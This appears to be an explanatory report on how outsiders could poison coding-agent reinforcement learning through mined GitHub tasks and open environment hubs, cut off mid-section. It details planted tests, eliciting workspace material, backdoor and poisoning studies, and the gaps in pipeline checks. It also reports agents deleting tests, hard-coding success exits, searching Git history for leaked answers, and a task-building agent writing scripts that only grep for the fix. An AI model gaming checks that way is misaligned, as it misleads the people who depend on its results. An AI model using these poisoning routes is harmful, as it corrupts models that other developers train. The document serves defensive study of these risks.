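# Poisoning coding agents through public code repositories and open environment hubs

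## How coding agents are trained on tasks taken from public code

A coding agent is a large language model that uses tools to work on software. It reads and edits files, runs commands and reads their output until it returns a final answer. The model chooses each action, and the software around it, called the harness, supplies the tools, instructions and workspace. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes the loop these agents run. The harness sends the model the history so far. If the reply contains a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the result to the history and sends the updated history back to the model. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool call.

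Developers train coding agents largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task several times, something scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. One complete attempt is called a rollout, or trajectory. When a program does the scoring, rather than a person or another model, the method is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), and the program is called the verifier. For code, the verifier usually runs tests. An environment is a task packaged with a prompt, a workspace the agent can act in, and code that scores the result. *The ultimate guide to RL environments* (Kolavi, Tunstall and colleagues, 2026) calls reinforcement learning "the main driver of capability gains" for models that act as agents, and describes training runs that draw on hundreds of thousands of environments.

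Because nobody writes that many tasks by hand, developers and researchers generate them automatically from GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code. Anyone can also upload finished environments to environment hubs, public registries from which others download them for training or testing. An outsider, meaning someone who has no access to a developer's systems and can only publish code, tests or environments in public places, might therefore try to make the resulting tasks reward behaviors the outsider chooses. This would be poisoning, which means deliberately placing material in training data or tasks so that the trained system behaves as an attacker wants. Whether this could work depends on how a fix in public code becomes a reward and how rewards change a model.

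### From a merged fix to a reward

Pylint, a program that checks Python code, includes pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a code base. A user opened an issue, a bug report on GitHub, reporting that pyreverse ignored Python's type hints. A contributor then fixed the problem and added tests for the new behavior in a pull request, a proposed change to the code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) discusses the task made from this issue and pull request.

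To make such a task, a pipeline resets the repository to the base commit, the saved state just before the fix, and uses the text of the issue as the prompt. It hides the contributor's code change, known as the gold patch, and the tests that came with it. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the gold patch is applied, so they detect the fix. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after, so they catch patches that break something else. The agent has to produce a change that passes both groups of tests.

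The pylint task belongs to SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023 whose problems come from resolved issues in 12 Python repositories. SWE-bench is meant for measuring models, but Gui points out that training collections such as SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym and SWE-smith use the same format of repository plus tests. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, the tasks in a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, come from the same kind of programmatic search through the history of public and private repositories.

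*Advances and Frontiers of LLM-based Issue Resolution in Software Engineering* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 175 papers and online resources, defines a task as a triple (D, C, T): an issue description D, a codebase C and tests T. The agent sees D and C and returns a patch P. Applying P to C gives a modified codebase C′, and running T on C′ gives an outcome r of 0 or 1. The agent never sees T, which is the only check on its patch. In a task mined from GitHub, people who took part in the project wrote all three parts, and whoever wrote the tests may well have written the fix too.

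*Li²SAO* (2026) describes a pipeline that scores each attempt by starting a fresh container (an isolated copy of the computing environment), resetting the repository to the base commit, applying the agent's patch, restoring the protected test files and then running the tests. The reward is 1 if every fail-to-pass test succeeds and every pass-to-pass test still succeeds, and 0 otherwise. The pipeline excludes attempts that fail for technical reasons, such as a container that would not start, from training instead of counting them as failures. Because it restores the protected test files before running the tests, an agent gains nothing by rewriting them in its workspace. This does not protect against flaws that were in the tests from the start, since restoring the files restores those flaws too.

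Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeLift*, call this all-or-nothing reward "a standard recipe" for training software engineering agents. Their own method instead gives partial credit, with more weight on tests that fewer of the attempted patches pass, to keep easy tests from swamping hard ones. The same rule would presumably give more weight to an odd test that most sound patches fail, so partial credit does not by itself make such a test less influential.

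### One update, worked through

A reward of 0 or 1 doesn't specify which parameters to change, so a training algorithm has to turn it into a parameter update. The most common algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Li and colleagues list as a dominant approach for this kind of training. GRPO samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and compares them. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) works out exactly what one GRPO step does when rewards are 0 or 1.

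Suppose that a model attempts the pylint task eight times and that two attempts pass. The rewards are two ones and six zeros.

- Mean reward: 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25
- Standard deviation: √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433
- Advantage of a passing rollout: (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 ≈ +1.73
- Advantage of a failing rollout: (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 ≈ −0.58

The advantage is the number by which the algorithm multiplies its push on a rollout. A positive value raises the probability of what the model wrote in that rollout, and a negative value lowers it. The two passing rollouts together carry about +3.46 and the six failing ones about −3.46, so the pushes balance. Bay and Yearick show that the whole step reduces to a single expression: the standard deviation, here 0.433, times the difference between the average passing rollout and the average failing one. (More precisely, it is the difference between the average directions in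 parameter space that would make each kind of rollout more likely.)

The exact figures vary with the implementation. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) uses a slightly different formula for the standard deviation, which gives about +1.62 and −0.54 for the same group. *FC-SWE* (2026) compares each rollout with the average of the others. Dr. GRPO drops the division and would give +0.75 and −0.25. In all of these, passing rollouts get a positive advantage and failing rollouts get a negative one. Under standard GRPO, a success gets a larger advantage when it is rarer. If only one of the eight rollouts had passed, its advantage would have been about +2.65.

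GRPO applies the advantage to every token (roughly, every word fragment) that the model wrote in the rollout, without examining the content of the patch. A rollout on a coding task may contain dozens of steps, including searches, false starts, edits and comments. *My FAULT* (2026) notes that GRPO gives every step of a trajectory the same credit. If both passing rollouts contain a long comment above each new function, the comments receive the same +1.73 as the lines that fixed the bug.

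Failing rollouts matter too, because the update depends on how they differ from passing ones. In a rough tally that treats every occurrence of a habit alike, the net push on that habit is 0.433 times the difference between its share among passing rollouts and its share among failing ones. The example counts below are invented.

| Habit | Passing rollouts with it (of 2) | Failing rollouts with it (of 6) | Net push |
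|---|---|---|---|
| Defines a function with the name that the tests import | 2 | 0 | +0.43 |
| Writes a long comment above each new function | 2 | 3 | +0.22 |
| Runs the existing tests before editing | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Adds a line to the changelog | 0 | 3 | −0.22 |

Training makes long comments more likely, even though they did not contribute to the fix. It does not reinforce running the existing tests, which is good practice, because the failed attempts did that too. Updating the changelog becomes less likely only because it appeared in failed attempts.

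Researchers who train such agents know the problem well. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this stage of training, calls outcome reward spread over the whole trajectory "the workhorse" and lists credit for single turns among the field's open problems. *SWE-MILE* (2026) notes that rewarding the final patch makes it hard to identify redundant behavior in successful attempts. According to *SWE-MeM* (2026), standard GRPO may reward problematic actions as long as the attempt succeeds. The paper's method withholds credit from certain steps, such as malformed tool calls and badly timed memory management. This requires a rule, set in advance, that recognizes the bad step, so it would miss a habit that looks like ordinary engineering.

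Accidental correlations like this should mostly cancel out over thousands of tasks, because long comments will appear in passing attempts on one task and failing attempts on the next. A correlation does not cancel out if it favors the same behavior every time a task comes up, or across many tasks. An outsider who wants to shape a model therefore needs a test or a workspace that reliably ties the chosen behavior to success.

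OpenAI once created such a steady link by mistake. Its *Where the goblins came from* recounts how training for a "Nerdy" personality option in ChatGPT gave particularly high rewards to metaphors with creatures in them, which nobody at the company noticed at the time. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, and a feedback loop in training carried the habit into other modes. The parallel is only partial, because the reward itself favored creature metaphors, whereas a passing test would merely coincide with the habit. But the episode shows a pointless habit spreading well beyond the small part of training that rewarded it.

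About a third of groups, or more, may produce no update. When all eight rollouts pass or all eight fail, the standard deviation is zero and there is nothing to compare. Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous on Big-Math, a set of some 215,000 mathematics problems. Gui, who builds training environments, looks for tasks with mixed results for this reason. Like an honest task, a poisoned one would produce an update only if the model sometimes passed it and sometimes failed.

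### Required, tolerated and elicited behavior

The most direct way a test can favor a behavior is to require it, as in the pylint task. The contributor's fix introduced a helper function named `get_annotation`. The issue never mentions that name, but the tests import the function by name, so a patch that solves the user's problem with a differently named helper crashes before any test runs. OpenAI calls tests like this narrow. In a training run, only rollouts that defined a function called `get_annotation` could earn a reward on this task. The name is harmless, and the contributor was not trying to influence any model.

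Tests can also require work that the task description doesn't mention. OpenAI's other example is a task from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. The original pull request fixed three separate problems in the same function, but the task description covers only one of them, while the tests check all three. Models often made the fix described and still failed. OpenAI was examining how such tests distort scores, which is their only effect in an evaluation, but in training they would also teach the model what code to write.

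Sometimes a test does not require a behavior but does not penalize it either. For example, a corrected pylint test that checked only the finished diagram would accept a patch that uses `get_annotation`, a patch that uses some other helper, and a patch that adds three unnecessary helpers. Training on this test would neither discourage nor encourage the unnecessary helpers directly. Like the long comments, they would become more or less common depending on which other behaviors they appear alongside.

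Tolerating a behavior has a stronger effect when the behavior makes passing easier. Gui lists familiar cases in which agents modify or delete tests, write code that recognizes the tests' particular inputs, or make the program exit early with a success signal. Protecting the test files prevents the first of these, but preventing the others depends on how thorough the tests are, and Li and colleagues note that weak test suites let incorrect patches through. An agent that happens to find such a shortcut passes more often, so the correlation with success arises by itself, and GRPO strengthens the shortcut as it would a real solution.

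Material in the workspace can also elicit a behavior, meaning it makes the agent more likely to try it, whatever the tests check. For example, if the module to be fixed already contains a dozen functions whose names begin with `get_`, a model that imitates nearby code will tend to pick such a name too. A contributor guide, an example file or a comment could have the same kind of influence. This may have no further effect if the tests accept any name, but if they require such a name, more rollouts will pass.

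Leftover version history is a real example of eliciting material. Gui explains that environment builders usually clone the full repository and reset it to the base commit, but later commits stay in Git's storage until a separate clean-up removes them. A careless build can therefore leave the gold patch in the agent's workspace. To see how models behave when the answer is absent, Gui gave them 20 difficult tasks from Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM, with future commits removed and the network blocked, and ran each model three times on each task. Nearly every model still searched for the answer in the repository's history, Git's raw storage or the file system. The exception was Claude Opus 4.8, the baseline, which did nothing that Gui counts as cheating. Gui thinks the models picked up the habit in training environments that leaked answers. That is plausible, but the experiment trained no models, so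 it cannot distinguish this explanation from others.

Elicitation matters because reward can strengthen only behavior the model sometimes produces. If none of the eight rollouts defines a function called `get_annotation`, all eight score 0 and the model learns nothing from the task. A behavior that appears in 1% of rollouts has about an 8% chance of appearing at least once in a group of eight, and one that appears in 0.1% of rollouts has a chance of under 1%. Long training runs include many groups, so they can still reinforce a rare behavior.

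Attack experiments on RLVR support this. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, observed that safety-trained models keep harmful answers in the "long tail" of their possible outputs, so a single sample rarely produces one but repeated sampling often does. Their attack altered only some of the training prompts and left the verifier unchanged. The altered prompts made these rare answers the ones that earned the reward, so training reinforced harmful answers the model could already produce.

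A model can also produce a behavior because it remembers it from public text. A Django task in OpenAI's audit has tests that require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning on that task shows it recalling the parameter from the release notes of a later Django version. OpenAI counted this as contamination because the model had seen the material before the test. In training, a model that remembered such an arbitrary requirement would sometimes meet it, and the reward could then reinforce that behavior.

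### Poisoning and its neighbors

Poisoning and reward hacking overlap but are different. Reward hacking is earning the reward without doing the intended task. It can happen without an attacker, for example when an honest contributor writes a weak test. Poisoning requires intent, but it doesn't require the agent to cheat. An attacker could plant a test that requires some extra behavior in an otherwise correct fix, and an agent that added the behavior would be doing the task as set. A check that looks only for cheating would not flag that rollout. The two overlap when an outsider plants a test because it accepts a shortcut.

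An attacker may use a poisoned task to instill a general tendency or a backdoor, a planted behavior that appears only when a particular cue, the trigger, is present. Researchers usually report an attack's strength as its attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attacker's chosen behavior appears. They also use these terms for several other attacks that involve public code or text but work differently.

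Some malicious repositories target agents already in use, which trigger hidden harmful code while carrying out a legitimate request. Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) built 384 such repositories for *Trojan Horse* and report an average success rate above 60%. The attack doesn't change the model's parameters, so an agent working elsewhere is not affected. A model trained on poisoned tasks, by contrast, would carry the harmful behavior into every project it worked on.

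Malware aimed at the training machines is an ordinary computer security problem. An environment is a program that somebody else wrote, and Kolavi and colleagues point out in their guide that some frameworks run environments inside the trainer's own Python installation, with no isolation between the two. They report no actual attack. Malicious code there might steal credentials or tamper with files the first time it ran, even if it taught the model nothing. Isolating the environment is the right defense against such code, but it does not fix a reward that favors the wrong behavior.

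Pretraining poisoning happens much earlier, when a model learns from text scraped from the web. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained small models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of text, 0.1% of it controlled by the attacker, and then turned them into command-line agents using clean data, with GRPO as the final stage. The backdoor survived in the largest model, which had 4 billion parameters. Given 32 tries per prompt, the agent issued the attacker's command at least once on 92.7% of prompts with one type of trigger and 10.5% with another. The higher figure was 92.0% before the last two stages, so clean reinforcement learning barely changed it. This kind of attacker writes documents and doesn't alter any tests or rewards. Hu and colleagues say they targeted pretraining because the data for later stages "is usually privately curated and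 safe". But tasks scraped from GitHub and environments downloaded from open hubs are also used in later stages, and their contents come from the public.

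## What published pipelines collect from GitHub and what they check

Several teams have published how they build training tasks for coding agents. Their software collects pull requests from thousands of public projects and turns the usable ones into tasks, with little or no human review. Hu and colleagues had earlier assumed that developers usually curate the data for the later stages of training in private.

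The collections have grown fast. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) describes 2,438 tasks from 11 popular Python repositories, with tests validated by experts. Fourteen months later, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported 807,693 tasks from 52,960 repositories in *SWE-Universe*. A language model did nearly all of the work of building them. The number of projects whose contributors could add material to a single training set had grown by a factor of almost 5,000.

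The pipelines choose repositories, then pull requests, build a container, obtain tests, write a task statement, and accept or reject the result, in much the same order. Every stage relies on something a contributor wrote.

### Choosing repositories

The most common requirement is popularity, measured in stars, which are bookmarks that any GitHub user can give a project. *SWE-Bench++* (Wang, Ramalho and colleagues, 2025) selects repositories with more than 100 stars, over 10,000 lines of code, recent commits and a recognizable testing framework. *SWE-Factory* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) was tested on 12 well-known projects with more than 2,500 stars each. *daVinci-Env* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) requires at least five stars for its OpenSWE collection and treats the star count as a proxy for "community validation and project maturity".

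*Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Scale-SWE, a collection that draws on Python projects that are among the 15,000 most-downloaded packages on PyPI, the main public index of Python software, or have at least 500 stars and five contributors. A language model then reads each project's README file and rejects projects that mainly train neural networks, wrap an outside service or teach beginners.

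Other pipelines select repositories for maintenance rather than popularity. The AutoBuilder pipeline in Kuaishou's *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) picks active repositories with well-configured continuous integration, which automatically builds and tests the project after each change. *SWE-Next* (2026) starts from a curated list of Python repositories and favors actively maintained ones with tests that run.

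The stated criteria for two collections include no popularity threshold. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) drew on more than 30,000 repositories that had permissive licenses and were more than 75% Python. For SWE-Universe, the largest collection, Chen and colleagues describe filters on individual pull requests but none on the standing of the project.

Thresholds like these exclude abandoned and throwaway projects, as intended. They measure how much attention a project gets as a whole, which people can inflate. A project with 20,000 stars may merge a change from a first-time contributor, though the contributor has to get it past the maintainers, whatever the star count.

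On average, one repository supplies a very small share of each collection. The average repository contributes about 15 tasks to SWE-Universe, 19 to Scale-SWE and 3 to 4 to OpenSWE, which is roughly 0.002% of SWE-Universe and 0.02% of Scale-SWE. These are averages, and the stated criteria set no limit on how many tasks one project may supply. Zhao and colleagues build containers for at most ten pull requests per repository, but only to save computing resources, and further pull requests from the same project reuse those containers.

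### Choosing pull requests

Badertdinov and colleagues give the most complete list of filters. They started with about 450,000 pull requests linked to issues. They kept a pull request if it was merged into the project's main branch, resolved exactly one issue, had an issue description longer than 10 characters, changed 1 to 15 files, and changed both tests and other code. About 153,400 candidates remained.

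Chen and colleagues started from 33.3 million pull requests opened between 2021 and 2025. They removed very large changes and those without recognizable tests, gave priority to pull requests with a linked issue, and kept about 1 million candidates. They later added 90,571 tasks from pull requests that had no linked issue, using each pull request's title and description as the problem statement. Zhao and colleagues reduced 6 million merged pull requests to 1 million by having a language model read each change and its description. The model discarded changes that only touched documentation, formatting or generated files.

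Merging is the closest thing to human approval in any of these lists. SWE-rebench, SWE-Bench++, SWE-Next and Scale-SWE all require it. The *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* relies on it most heavily, using merge status as "a natural correctness supervision signal" for one large body of training data. A merge means that somebody with write access accepted the change, but that person may not have read the tests and may also be the author, as often happens in small projects. None of the stated filters requires review by a second person.

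KAT-Coder-V2's pipeline also pairs issues with fixes without needing an explicit link between them. It converts each issue and each merged pull request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and pairs the two if the similarity between their lists exceeds a threshold. Which fix is treated as the solution to which problem therefore depends on the wording of the two texts.

| Collection | Source | Starting pool | Finished tasks | Repositories | Popularity or activity requirement |
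|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Factory | Guo, Wang and colleagues | 671 issues | 269 | 12 | over 2,500 stars |
| SWE-Bench++ | Wang and colleagues | millions of candidates | 11,133 | 3,971 | over 100 stars |
| SWE-rebench | Badertdinov and colleagues | 450,000 pull requests | 21,336 | 3,468 | none stated |
| AutoBuilder | *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* | not stated | 30,000 | over 8,000 | active, with continuous integration |
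| OpenSWE | Fu and colleagues | 572,114 pull requests | 45,320 | 12,800 | 5 stars |
| Scale-SWE | Zhao and colleagues | 6 million pull requests | 100,000 | 5,200 | 500 stars or high downloads |
| SWE-Universe | Chen and colleagues | 33.3 million pull requests | 807,693 | 52,960 | none stated |

In the four collections that began with hundreds of thousands of pull requests or more, 2% to 8% of the starting pool survived. The starting pools contained ordinary pull requests, many of which lack tests, a usable issue or a project that still builds. In SWE-Universe, 75.9% of the candidates that had already passed the filters became tasks.

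### Building the container

The tests need a working copy of the project with the right versions of its dependencies. In SWE-Gym, people set this up by hand. The newer pipelines use language models, which work from files that the project's contributors wrote.

In SWE-rebench, a model looks for installation instructions in repository files such as the README or setup script and writes up to three candidate recipes. If installation fails, it revises the recipe using the error messages. This produced a working recipe for at least one task in 31% of repositories. OpenSWE and SWE-Factory use separate agents to gather setup information, write the container file, write the test script and diagnose failures. KAT-Coder-V2's agents start from the repository's own container files, dependency lists and integration scripts. Wang and colleagues restrict their model to filling in blanks in vetted templates,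 which among other things prevent the project's code from running with administrator rights.

This stage checks whether the project installs and its tests run. Wang and colleagues build each container three times and keep only those that start successfully every time, which measures reliability. The templates' security settings protect the computer that runs the container but do not protect the reward.

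A finished container holds the whole repository as it stood before the fix, plus its outside dependencies, and any of this could affect the agent's behavior. Several pipelines remove the version history that would reveal the fix, and Scale-SWE screens READMEs to discard unsuitable projects, but no paper describes checking the rest of what the agent will read.

### Obtaining the tests

SWE-rebench, SWE-Bench++ and SWE-Factory take their tests from the pull request. SWE-rebench splits each change by file, putting changes to test files in the test patch and everything else in the gold patch. Whoever wrote the pull request therefore also wrote the verifier, and sometimes the issue.

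Projects often lack tests for a given fix, so other teams have a model write them. In SWE-Universe an agent writes a script, 28 lines long on average, whose exit code determines the reward. The script can run the contributor's tests, or the agent can write a new test if those are hard to run on their own. For a bug in a Python font library, the agent wrote mock objects and its own tests for the faulty code. In OpenSWE the agent selects the tests relevant to the issue and adds others for situations the pull request didn't cover. In Scale-SWE an agent writes 2 to 10 tests when the developers supplied none.

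Model-written tests take some control away from the contributor. Zhao and colleagues instruct their agent to use the project's existing public interface rather than call newly added functions directly. The agent must also rewrite any test that crashes on the old code because something is missing. Such a rule would have prevented the pylint test that accepts only a helper called `get_annotation`.

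But the contributor still supplies the reference solution. The agent works out what the fix is for from the contributor's change and description, and the tests it writes count as correct only if the contributor's code passes them. If that code does something extra, a test may check for it, depending on whether the model treats it as part of the fix. None of these papers measures how often tests check for such extras. An outsider's influence is probably weaker and less predictable here than where the contributor's own tests decide the reward.

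*R2E-Gym* (2025) goes further by replacing the human-written issues and tests that SWE-Gym depends on with synthetic ones. Guo, Wang and colleagues report that it produced more than 8,700 environments through automated test writing and back-translation, in which a model writes the problem description from an existing code change. An outsider no longer writes the issue or the tests, but can still supply the code change from which a model derives both.

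SWE-smith works differently. It breaks working code on purpose and asks the agent to repair it, and it produced over 50,000 tasks from 128 repositories this way. Alibaba's Qwen team extended the approach to several more programming languages. Its *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that inserts bugs through model rewriting and fixed rules, keeps a bug only if the existing tests fail and undoing the change repairs them, has a model write the issue, and withholds the test files that expose the bug. The result is about 800,000 tasks. (The figure is close to SWE-Universe's 807,693, but that number counts tasks from real pull requests.)

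Here an outsider can influence tasks through code and tests already in the repository, because the existing tests set the reward and the original code is the gold patch, but they don't choose the bug or the issue. They also don't need any particular pull request to be selected. One old test can help verify every bug inserted into the code it covers, so a single odd requirement could recur across many tasks. Starting from curated repositories limits this risk. SWE-smith uses 128 repositories, compared with SWE-Universe's 52,960, and the Qwen team builds on existing datasets that already contain working environments. However, some of those datasets, including SWE-rebench, were built by automated mining.

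### Writing the task statement

In SWE-rebench the statement is the original GitHub issue, which may leave out details that the tests depend on, as in the pylint task. Guo, Wang and colleagues measured one form of this problem. Of the 778 tasks their automatic check accepted, manual inspection found 60 (about 8%) whose tests could not start on the old code. In one task from attrs, a Python library for writing classes, the tests import a function, `to_bool`, that only the fix defines.

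The teams have responded in three ways, which affect what a model would learn. Guo, Wang and colleagues recommend removing such tasks, which also removes the arbitrary requirement. Wang and colleagues keep many of them, because a test that can't start on the old code often means the change adds a feature rather than fixing a bug. When their judging model finds that the tests rely on details the issue leaves out, software extracts the names and signatures and adds them to the statement as hints. Zhao and colleagues have Google's Gemini 3 Pro write every statement after reading the pull request and the tests. They instruct it to specify any new interface the tests need without revealing the solution.

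Hints make the task fairer, but they also turn a contributor's private choice into an official instruction, which probably makes that choice less effective at shaping a model. If the statement asks for `to_bool`, nearly every rollout will use the name, so GRPO will barely reinforce it, and the model will practice following the instruction instead. When only some rollouts happen to meet an unstated requirement, GRPO strongly reinforces meeting it, so the tasks with the vaguest statements leave the most room for a hidden preference.

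When a model writes the task statement, its input includes whatever the contributor wrote. KAT-Coder-V2's AutoBuilder generates instructions from the code change, the linked issue and the surrounding code, then filters them for clarity and for leaked implementation details. Neither filter checks for a hidden aim, which an outsider would have no reason to reveal.

### Accepting the task

Every pipeline that builds runnable tasks applies some version of the same test. In the notation of Li and colleagues (description D, codebase C, tests T), with G for the gold patch, a pipeline accepts the task if

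- T fails on C, and
- T passes on C with G applied.

SWE-rebench applies this to the fail-to-pass tests and also requires that the pass-to-pass tests keep passing. SWE-Next runs a fixed test command on the versions before and after the merge. SWE-Universe and SWE-Factory reduce the outcome to an exit code. Guo, Wang and colleagues compared exit codes with manual readings of 2,085 test logs and found that they matched every time.

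This condition does not include the description D, so a task can satisfy it even if its tests check something the issue never asked for, as the SymPy task in OpenAI's audit does. G and T usually come from the same pull request, so the condition shows that one contributor's tests agree with that contributor's code, without adding independent evidence.

Some teams therefore add a judgment about meaning, usually from another model. Badertdinov and colleagues trained a model on human ratings to predict whether an issue is clear, whether a task is hard, and whether the tests verify the intended fix without depending too much on implementation details. The last prediction bears most directly on planted requirements, and it was the least accurate. It was right on 67% of 413 examples, compared with 56% for always guessing the more common answer. The team labels each task with these predictions and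 leaves filtering to users.

Chen and colleagues built a judging agent that looks at the statement, the container, the tests and sometimes the gold patch. Its judgments agreed with human labels 78.72% of the time, and they report that ambiguous statements and misaligned tests remain in their data. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* describes a quality-assurance agent that removes such tasks before final inclusion. A judge like this might well reject a planted requirement because it doesn't match the issue. But the published accuracy comes from ordinary flawed tasks, and nobody in these papers tried the judge on tests designed to look reasonable.

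The pipelines do guard against cheating by their own building agent. An agent told to produce a script that fails on the old code and passes on the new can write one that only searches the source files for the text of the fix, without running anything. Chen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 build tasks from 320 pull requests. It succeeded on 85.0% if such scripts count and on 77.8% if they don't. A detector in SWE-Universe now inspects each script while the agent works and rejects those that use this trick. Fu and colleagues have an agent read the logs of successful runs for hard-coded exit codes and similar shortcuts. Both checks examine whether the verifier really runs the code, so neither covers a contributor's test that runs the code but requires odd behavior.

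Human review is rare and small in scale. Four senior doctoral students audited 100 random tasks from Scale-SWE and judged 94 valid, with correct environments, tests and statements. This is good evidence about the typical task, but an audit of this size could easily miss rare poisoned ones. If 100 of the 100,000 tasks were poisoned, a random sample of 100 would contain none of them about 90% of the time. The reviewers were also checking for correctness rather than poisoning.

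Some teams select tasks once more just before training. The Qwen team estimates how often a model passes each task, then drops tasks that are too easy and failures that look like noise. Chen and colleagues do the same with trial rollouts. Fu and colleagues ran a model four times on each task and kept the successful attempts from tasks it solved once or twice. Like Gui, these teams want tasks with mixed results, so a task with a planted requirement that the model meets only some of the time would seem suitably difficult.

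### What nobody checks

Stage by stage, contributors and pipelines divide the work as follows.

| Stage | What an outside contributor writes | What pipelines check | What the check measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing repositories | The project, its README and its license | Stars, downloads, number of contributors, language, license, recent activity | Whether people have noticed the project and whether its license permits reuse |
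| Choosing pull requests | The code change, its description and often the issue | Merge status, linked issue, size, presence of tests | Whether someone with write access accepted the change and whether it can become a task |
| Building a container | Dependency lists, setup scripts and the files that the agent will read | Whether the project installs and its tests run | Whether the software works reliably |
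| Obtaining tests | The tests, or the code for which a model writes tests | Whether the test script really runs the code | Whether the building agent took a shortcut |
| Writing the task statement | The issue, or the text and code that a model summarizes | Length, clarity, leaked solutions, match with the tests | Whether a solver could know what the tests demand |
| Accepting the task | The gold patch and the tests together | Failure before the fix, success after it, repeat runs, pass rates | Whether the tests separate the old code from the new, and whether the task is hard enough to be useful |

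None of these papers describes a check on who wrote the tests or why. The closest checks are star and contributor counts, which describe the project, and the merge, which shows that a change was accepted but not why. Zhao and colleagues likewise instruct their filtering models to judge whether a project has substantial internal logic and whether a change is more than trivial. The models can accept an empty description as long as the code is not empty.

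The papers are easier to understand as work on data quality. Chen and colleagues write about weak verifiers, low yield and cost. Badertdinov and colleagues worry that bad tests will penalize correct solutions. Both papers assume that contributors are honest people who sometimes wrote vague issues and narrow tests, which is surely right for nearly all of GitHub.

Checking authorship would not require new data. The teams already use the origin of tasks to exclude pull requests that overlap with the benchmarks they will test their models on. Each Scale-SWE task records the repository, its owner, the pull request number and the commit. Anyone with these records could look up who wrote a task's tests and count how many tasks trace back to the same person, but judging that person's motives would be much harder.

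### Which models have trained on such tasks

Qwen3-Coder-Next is the best-documented case among released models. It is an open-weight model with 80 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active at a time. Material from GitHub enters its training at several points. The Qwen team first trains it on pull requests rewritten as a problem, some code and an edit, and on a larger model's successful attempts at tasks the team built automatically. The team then uses reinforcement learning to train a specialist model for software engineering on its own mined environments and on open datasets that include SWE-Gym and SWE-rebench. Finally, it transfers the skills of this and other specialists into the released model through distillation. A behavior that a planted test reinforced in the specialist would also have to carry over in distillation to reach the released model.

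The case also shows how one mined task can reach several developers. Badertdinov and colleagues at Nebius, a cloud company, published SWE-rebench for anyone to use. The Qwen team trained on it, and Fu and colleagues trained models on it for comparison. An outsider whose pull request got into SWE-rebench could have reached all of these teams without knowing they existed.

Chen and colleagues say they applied their method to Qwen3-Max-Thinking, Alibaba's flagship model at the time, which then scored 75.3% on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench. Kuaishou trained KAT-Coder-V2 on more than 2 million samples taken from merged pull requests and their issues, and on AutoBuilder's 30,000 tasks. The 2 million samples involve no verifier. The model learns from them to find the files that need changing and to write the repair, so a contributor's code can influence it through direct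 imitation.

Research groups mostly use mined tasks for imitation as well. Zhao and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 attempt 25,000 of their tasks, kept 71,498 attempts that passed all the tests, and trained a smaller Qwen model on them. The Qwen model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 22% to 64%. Fu and colleagues trained two models on about 13,000 successful attempts, and the models scored 62.4% and 66.0%. Neither group used reinforcement learning, but the verifier still determined which attempts the new models were trained on. A planted requirement would therefore filter the training examples. It could pass on only behavior that the model making the attempts already shows some of the time, and unlike GRPO, this kind of training doesn't compare successes with failures.

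Little is public beyond these reports. Chen and colleagues note that the developers of DeepSeek-V3.2 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash have built tens or hundreds of thousands of tasks without disclosing the technical details. Fu and colleagues in turn cite SWE-Universe itself as an industrial system with unreleased infrastructure. These papers mention Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as competitors or suppliers of tools. They don't establish whether these three companies train on mined pull requests, which projects those come from, or what checks the companies run on the people who wrote them. A company might screen authors carefully without disclosing it.

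## How open environment hubs accept and distribute training tasks

A change on GitHub reaches a model only if someone else's pipeline selects it, rebuilds the project and turns the change into a task. Environment hubs skip most of those steps. Contributors upload finished tasks, including the code that computes the reward, and trainers load them with a command or two. Three open systems have enough documentation to compare: Prime Intellect's Environments Hub, OpenEnv from Meta and Hugging Face, and the registry for tasks in the Harbor format.

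### Why the hubs exist

Prime Intellect, a San Francisco startup, opened its Environments Hub to the public in August 2025. In the announcement, *Environments Hub* (2025), it objected that new companies were building environments solely to sell them to a handful of large, closed labs, and argued that open models would fall further behind if good environments stayed expensive and private. According to Prime Intellect's *Overview*, environments were also often tied to one training framework, which made them hard for others to reuse, and the popular evaluation suites offered little for agents.

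Meta and Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, made a similar case when they announced OpenEnv in October. In Hugging Face's *Building the Open Agent Ecosystem Together* (2025), they wrote that open development needs developers and their tools as well as computing power. They expected shared environments to help people reproduce published methods and to confine agents to sandboxes that hold only the tools a task needs.

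Some evidence supports openness. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid et al., 2025) describes a 106-billion-parameter model that Prime Intellect trained with its own open software and environments. The model outscored GLM-4.5-Air, which the Chinese company Z.ai built from the same base model, on all six benchmarks compared. Openness should also help security, because anyone can download a public environment and read how it computes the reward, while only the seller and the buyer can inspect one sold privately. This helps a trainer only if somebody reads the code, and hubs differ in how much review they arrange.

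### Prime Intellect's Environments Hub

An environment on this hub is an installable Python package. Senghaas and colleagues list its parts:

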